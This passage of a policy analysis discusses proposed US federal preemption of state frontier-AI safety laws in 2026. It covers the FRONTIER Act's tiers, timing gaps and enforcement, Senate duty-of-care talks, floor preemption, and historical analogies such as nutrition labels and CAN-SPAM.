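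The president's support was also uncertain. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the safety provisions over seven weeks and narrowed the preemption, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, but its preemption clause has no expiry date.

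Under the bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reporting of safety incidents. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for state governments' own AI. Unlike the June summary, it doesn't name common-law remedies, though ordinary negligence law would probably count as generally applicable.

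| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Overridden for three years | Main duties probably overridden, with no end date |
| California's training-data summaries | Overridden for three years | Probably survive |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Duties on developers probably overridden for three years | Probably survives |
| Connecticut's layoff disclosures | Survive | Survive |

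The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would preempt the laws in the first row. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only obligations that states create after the act passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive, much as older state taxes on internet access survived the 1998 tax moratorium. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. That is good evidence of the sponsors' intent, but a court would start with the text. Adding one sentence to the bill could settle the question.

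The bill would put companies into three tiers:

- Any frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, and register with the Commerce Department.
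- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months.

These duties draw on the stricter parts of several state laws. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's and replaces the 15 days in the June draft. Registration resembles New York's ownership filings, and the compliance audit resembles Illinois's. The top-tier assessment goes beyond all three state laws because it evaluates whether a company's safety plan is good enough, while a compliance audit checks only whether the company followed the plan.

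The bill's spending test would cover some companies that the states' revenue test misses. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would not need one under the federal bill, and its state could no longer require one.

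#### When the federal duties would start

The preemption clause has no delayed start, but many of the federal duties do. Suppose the bill as introduced became law on March 1, 2027. The overridden parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would become unenforceable that day, and the federal duties would begin in stages:

| Federal duty | When it would bind companies |
| --- | --- |
| Reports on new models | March 1, 2027 |
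| Reports of most critical safety incidents | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by August 28, 2027 |
| Frameworks, compliance audits and registration | March 1, 2028 for developers that already qualify |
| Assessments of the largest developers | A year after Commerce licenses the first organization able to do them |

The regulatory gap would therefore last a year for frameworks and about six months for most incident reports. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but during that year neither the overridden state laws nor the new act would require them to follow those frameworks. They would still have to report life-threatening incidents to law enforcement within 24 hours.

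The framework duty would begin on schedule even if Commerce was late with its detailed rules, because the main requirements are in the bill. The assessment duty is less certain, because it would not begin until Commerce licensed someone to do the assessments. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but companies would lose nothing if it missed that deadline. Carmakers were in a similar position while they waited for the seatbelt-reminder rule.

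Congress could close most of the gap by keeping each state requirement in force until the matching federal one takes effect, as it did for nutrition labels.

#### Enforcement and emergency powers

The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, so a slow federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state one.

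The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws provides. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

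The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Under the bill, officials citing such a risk would have to make written findings and offer the company a hearing. If the secretary chose not to use the emergency power, no state could issue such an order instead.

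The standard could weaken over time because Commerce could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build dangerous models that use less computing power and so fall outside the standard. States could pass laws covering smaller models, but the bill would block them from requiring incident reports about any AI model, including those not subject to federal reporting. The bill has no whistleblower section, but California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three preempted areas.

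The bill went to two House committees. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, called in August for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By late September, Congress looked unlikely to act on AI's main dangers before the midterms, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

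### The Senate talks

Senators were meanwhile discussing a law that could go further. In September, Stan summarized a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under their draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

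A duty of care would require more of companies than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which mainly require them to disclose what they do. A company could publish an honest framework showing weak safeguards and still comply with much of state law, but it might breach a duty of care. The power to block a release could also prevent harm, whereas companies file incident reports after an incident has occurred.

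The senators had not published a text, and the reported terms did not settle which state laws the draft would override, how long it would override them, or who could sue a company that breached its duty. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to verify and test their models with government experts.

### Trahan's floor and the new Congress

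On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision would change the preemption clause to "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text.

A floor would largely remove the danger of a regulatory gap. If a federal duty started late, a state with a similar or stricter duty could keep enforcing its own, provided the federal text requires state law to be compared with the federal duties already in force. But companies would still have to follow differing state laws, so the change would give up much of the uniformity the industry wants.

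The text would need to say how to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline, but California protects whistleblowers and the July bill does not. If a court compared the laws one provision at a time, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower protections. The result would be harder to predict if the court compared the laws as a whole. Congress faced a similar choice over California's car standards in 1977 and chose to have them compared as a whole.

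Any of these bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which should help proposals that leave more power to the states. But any bill will still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A floor will probably be hard to pass even with a Democratic House, because Obernolte has long supported preemption and the White House wants a minimally burdensome standard.

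### The closest earlier mechanisms

No earlier case matches an AI proposal exactly, so the table pairs each proposal with the earlier mechanism closest to it in how it treats state law and what it puts in place. The match for the Senate talks is the least certain because it is based on reported terms.

| AI proposal | Closest earlier mechanism | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | It would have barred state laws for a set period without a federal rule on the same subject. |
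| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The CFTC's lawsuits over event contracts | The executive branch challenges state laws in court without a new statute from Congress. |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | House bill on automated vehicles, 2017 | States would have lost power over a product's development at once, with some federal duties following later. |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | It would set a lasting federal ceiling on defined subjects and let state officials enforce the federal rule. |
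| Senate talks, September 2026 | Medical device law, 1976 | The government could keep a dangerous product off the market, and states would lose power to add their own rules. |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Consumer finance law passed after the 2008 crisis | State laws that give more protection than the federal rule would survive. |

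## How far the earlier cases carry over to AI

An AI bill's resemblance to an earlier statute is useful only if the reasons for the earlier result also apply to AI. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins asked whether Congress's three usual reasons for preemption applied: conflicting state laws, one state imposing its rules on the whole country, and a need for federal expertise. They thought the first two problems had not yet appeared, but that the third reason applied to some extent to general-purpose models, which companies develop once for a national market. They concluded that Congress did not need to preempt all state AI laws and could start with national security risks and perhaps transparency, leaving most uses of AI to the states.

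Since then, New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on frontier developers, while Colorado, the most likely outlier, has replaced its law with a milder one. These changes probably strengthen the case for a federal rule on frontier safety and weaken the case for overriding state laws on the uses of AI.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of preemption argue that states are passing many different AI laws, which each add to developers' costs and together will slow American AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But most state AI laws do not regulate how companies develop models. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, 22 states banned the use of AI in 2024 to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. That year, 17 states restricted AI in political advertising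 or required its disclosure, and 15 funded AI research.

The laws on frontier developers overlap much more than they conflict. A developer can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois. If it reports a theft of model weights within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows some additional requirements, such as Illinois's audit and the ownership filings in both New York and Illinois, but a company can meet these and still obey the other states' laws.

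Most published cost estimates concern laws other than frontier safety laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the result depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, puts the cost to a small California business at nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure is for privacy and cybersecurity rules. Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) uses four language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

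Rinehart's earlier study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, is more relevant because it includes a proposed federal reporting rule for AI. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work. In the version published by the think tank AEI, Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, compared with an official estimate of 333. These estimates are weak evidence for Rinehart's conclusion that officials underestimate compliance costs, because they are chatbots' guesses and ChatGPT's was below the official figure. At $300 an hour, even 1,140 hours would cost $342,000, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer under California's law. Kevin Frazier, who favors preemption, said in a Lawfare discussion that compliance costs are close to negligible relative to revenue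 for the largest companies.

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that state laws meant to restrain large companies protect them from smaller rivals. This is plausible for laws on hiring or lending software, which start-ups also sell, but it is a weak argument against the frontier AI laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

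Supporters of preemption have a better argument about future laws. A New York bill that Fu and Phillips-Robins discuss would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. If New York forbade a release that California allowed, the developer would have to withhold the model from New Yorkers or from everyone. Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that Congress can act quickly against an extreme state law, as it did with Vermont's food labels. But Vermont passed that law in 2014, two years before it took effect, and Congress might have much less time to respond to a state AI law.

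### Does only the federal government have the expertise?

Thierer argues that Congress should preempt state regulation of frontier models partly because state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. It is difficult to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because testers need specialist knowledge, access to the model before its release, and information about what real attackers are trying to do.

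The federal government has some ability to test advanced AI models. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with fewer safeguards so it could see what the models were capable of. Its agreements also allow classified testing. No state appears to have anything comparable.

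But the center is small and unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP includes a temporary loan and puts the center's funding at about $15 million. IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million for a minimal program and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Representative Obernolte has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Other agencies have had trouble too. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use the model.

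The federal work is also becoming harder for outsiders to judge. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. After reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its research, Senator Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let it continue (Budd, 2026).

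By November the center had stopped publishing its test reports, and two former officials said the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. It still writes guidance under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on one such draft. Some test results need to stay secret, but secrecy makes it harder for states to know whether federal testing can adequately replace their own rules.

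A state can enforce many duties without classified information. It can check whether a company published a framework, followed it, reported a theft on time or punished a whistleblower, and it can sue if the company broke the law. California suspended Cruise's permits without having better engineers than NHTSA. But a state would struggle to judge whether a company's protections against biological misuse are adequate.

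Bullock argues that federal expertise takes so long to build that Congress should start now. This is a good reason to fund federal testing and give regulators power to act on the results, but it does not show that states should stop enforcing disclosure laws. Federal expertise may not be enough on its own, since lending became riskier after the 2004 exemption for national banks even though the federal bank regulator had plenty of expertise.

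### Would barring states first make Congress act?

In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro makes the opposite argument from Hills. Castro says that supporters of regulation now take their proposals to the friendliest state legislature, and that they would have to negotiate a national compromise if Congress closed that route.

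Castro is probably right about the people who want regulation, but a compromise also needs the companies' agreement. In the earlier bargaining example, companies lost their reason to accept a federal rule once Congress barred the states from regulating. Preemption therefore moves the pressure to compromise from companies to their critics, who have less to offer in a deal.

Some of the evidence supports Castro. Trafficking victims persuaded Congress to pass FOSTA after Section 230 blocked state laws, though that took almost six years. Breach notification is still the best evidence against Hills.

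Castro cites the Take It Down Act as proof that Congress can regulate AI. The act fits Hills's theory at least as well, because Congress passed it in 2025, when states were free to act and many had just passed laws on AI-generated sexual images. State laws also influence members of Congress directly. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed away from a compromise on the 2025 moratorium partly to protect her state's law on the use of artists' voices and likenesses, according to The Regulatory Review. Alvarez reports that she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy.

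The negotiations since then suggest that state power gives supporters of regulation something to trade. Obernolte backed the 2025 moratorium but proposed substantial federal duties a year later. When the July 2026 bill narrowed preemption, a critic of the June draft welcomed both that change and the auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases. But alarm about Mythos may have influenced the negotiations as much as state laws did.

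A coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026) asks Congress to preempt state laws temporarily while it works on a lasting national approach. That would keep some pressure on companies, unless they won an extension. Overall, the evidence for Hills is imperfect but better than the evidence for Castro.

### Can states test rules for the country?

Opponents of preemption argue that nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI, so states should try different approaches and Congress should copy what works. Congress did this with New York's stablecoin guidance, and the frontier bills borrow heavily from California. The Regulatory Review quotes a Senate committee that made a similar argument about consumer finance after the 2008 crisis, saying that preempting state laws would deprive the federal government of "an important source of information and reason to ...".

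Thierer objects that one or two large states can force their rules on everyone. If every developer follows California's law nationwide, there are no unaffected users to compare against. A state that preferred a lighter rule could not test it either, because its residents would be using the same models.

The effect of state AI laws on safety would be hard to measure. Researchers could estimate the effect of breach notification laws partly because identity theft was common. AI catastrophes will hopefully be very rare, and one that began in Illinois could kill people in Ohio. Even after ten years without a disaster, researchers would have little evidence about which state's law was best.

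States can still find out whether a rule is practical to administer. California has already learned that a company can satisfy its law with a vague framework. Illinois will learn whether auditors chosen and paid by developers ever report serious problems, and New York will learn whether companies can provide useful incident reports within 72 hours. Congress would benefit from knowing this before writing a permanent rule.

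States can also abandon bad rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's 2024 law and that Texas greatly narrowed its own version before passing it. Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it. The process was messy, but it kept an unpopular rule from spreading. States can also compare the outcomes of laws on how employers, schools or police use AI, as they do with other laws.

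### Four ways AI is different

Breach notification laws cover almost any business that holds personal data, while only a few companies train models above the frontier threshold. Those companies can afford to comply with several laws, which weakens the argument that differing state rules cost too much. A national regulator could also know each company well. But every large state's rule can affect users across the country, which strengthens the case for a federal decision. A few rich companies can also lobby effectively. Alvarez notes that large technology companies have opposed comprehensive federal privacy bills that would have given them more uniform rules.

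**Fast change.** Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by June the Commerce Department was restricting another of its models, Fable 5. A one-year regulatory gap may therefore span several generations of models. But a rigid federal rule can also become outdated quickly. The FTC took 12 years to make its second update to the children's privacy rule, which would be far too slow for frontier AI, and Bullock worries that Congress could lock in a rule designed for the models of 2026. Fast change is a reason to oppose both long moratoriums and detailed ceilings, and to favor general duties, such as managing catastrophic risk, with technical requirements that an agency can update. State statutes can become outdated too, although several legislatures have more chances to notice a problem than one does.

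**Catastrophic or irreversible harm.** Regulators have often learned from accidents, as with aircraft and medical devices. That approach fails if the first accident is too large. Suppose a safety rule costs AI developers $50 million a year in total. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the rule cuts that risk by a tenth, it saves an average of $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the rule saves only $1 million a year, less than it costs. The earlier cases on spam and sports betting provide no evidence about which probability is closer to the truth.

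If the risk is substantial, even a short gap is hard to justify, and so is relying mainly on lawsuits afterward. Federal testing is then also more valuable, because one state's mistake would harm people in every state. But critics say nuclear and drug regulation has done harm by being too cautious, and an overly cautious national AI regulator could do the same by delaying medical advances or better defenses against cyberattacks.

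**Competition with China.** Castro and Thierer warn that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of a patchwork of state laws. Castro notes that China regulates AI too, but without conflicting sets of rules. The importance of this concern depends on how much state laws slow American developers, and the current frontier laws probably slow them very little. A strict federal rule could slow developers just as much, so the argument is mainly about how demanding the rules are, not who writes them.

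Competition also makes some safety rules more attractive. The frontier laws require companies to explain how they protect model weights, and stolen weights could help a rival country catch up without doing the same research. The federal government is better placed than the states to deal with foreign spies, control exports and assess Chinese models. The federal center has published evaluations of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These advantages support a strong federal role in security but give little reason to preempt state whistleblower protections or incident reporting requirements.

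### Which design features have worked?

The earlier cases offer some support for each of six design features, but each also has a counterexample.

| Design feature | Supporting case | Best counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement standard before displacement | Nutrition labels: states kept their rules until the matching federal ones were ready | Bank lending, 2004: weaker federal rules applied at once, and lending became riskier |
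| Floor instead of ceiling | Car emissions: Congress relaxed its ceiling after ten years because states could not require cleaner cars | Nutrition labels: a ceiling was prompt and demanding |
| Expiry date for preemption | Internet access taxes: Congress had to keep voting on the ban, and states briefly regained their power | The same ban: Congress eventually made it permanent |
| Agency deadline | Nutrition labels: the draft would have become final automatically, and the FDA was only about two months late | Rear seatbelt reminders: companies will have to comply 16 years after Congress ordered the rule |
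| State enforcement | Children's privacy: New York joined the federal case against YouTube | Spam: states could sue, but spam kept growing |
| Surviving injury suits | Brand-name drugs: lawsuits continue alongside federal approval and can uncover hazards | Airbags: the Supreme Court blocked a suit despite a savings clause |

Having a federal replacement ready before displacing state law matters more for AI than it did for food labels, because AI models change quickly. But the banking case shows that having one ready in time is not enough, so Congress could also require a finding that each federal duty is at least as protective as the state duty it replaces.

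Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A floor seems better for disclosure and incident reporting, since companies can usually satisfy the strictest state at modest cost. The case for a ceiling is stronger when a government decides whether a company may release a model, because the company cannot compromise between two conflicting decisions. A floor would be harder to pass if industry opposed it, but a ceiling does not guarantee industry's support. The July bill had a ceiling, and Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

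The evidence for expiry dates is thin. An expiry date is most useful if it ends the preemption and leaves the federal duties in place, as the June draft would have done. Companies would still want an extension, but the public would still have some rules if they didn't get one.

An agency deadline works better when companies also need the rule. If Congress delayed preemption of each state duty until the matching federal rule took effect, developers who wanted uniformity would have a reason to help the agency finish. The July bill would have given officials 180 days for three sets of rules, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but its preemption would not have depended on those rules.

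State enforcement would probably work better against frontier developers than it did against spammers, who could hide their identities or operate from abroad. State officials know who the main American developers are, and several attorneys general could share the cost of a case. But many officials could also bring overlapping suits over the same incident, so a federal law might need to coordinate those suits.

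Castro relies on tort law to deal with some harmful AI products, and tort law may work reasonably well when an injury is limited and its cause is clear. After *Geier*, a savings clause meant to preserve those suits should say that neither compliance with a federal rule nor an agency's decision to leave companies a choice blocks them. But lawsuits would provide little compensation for the largest disasters. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay at most 5% of a $1 trillion loss.
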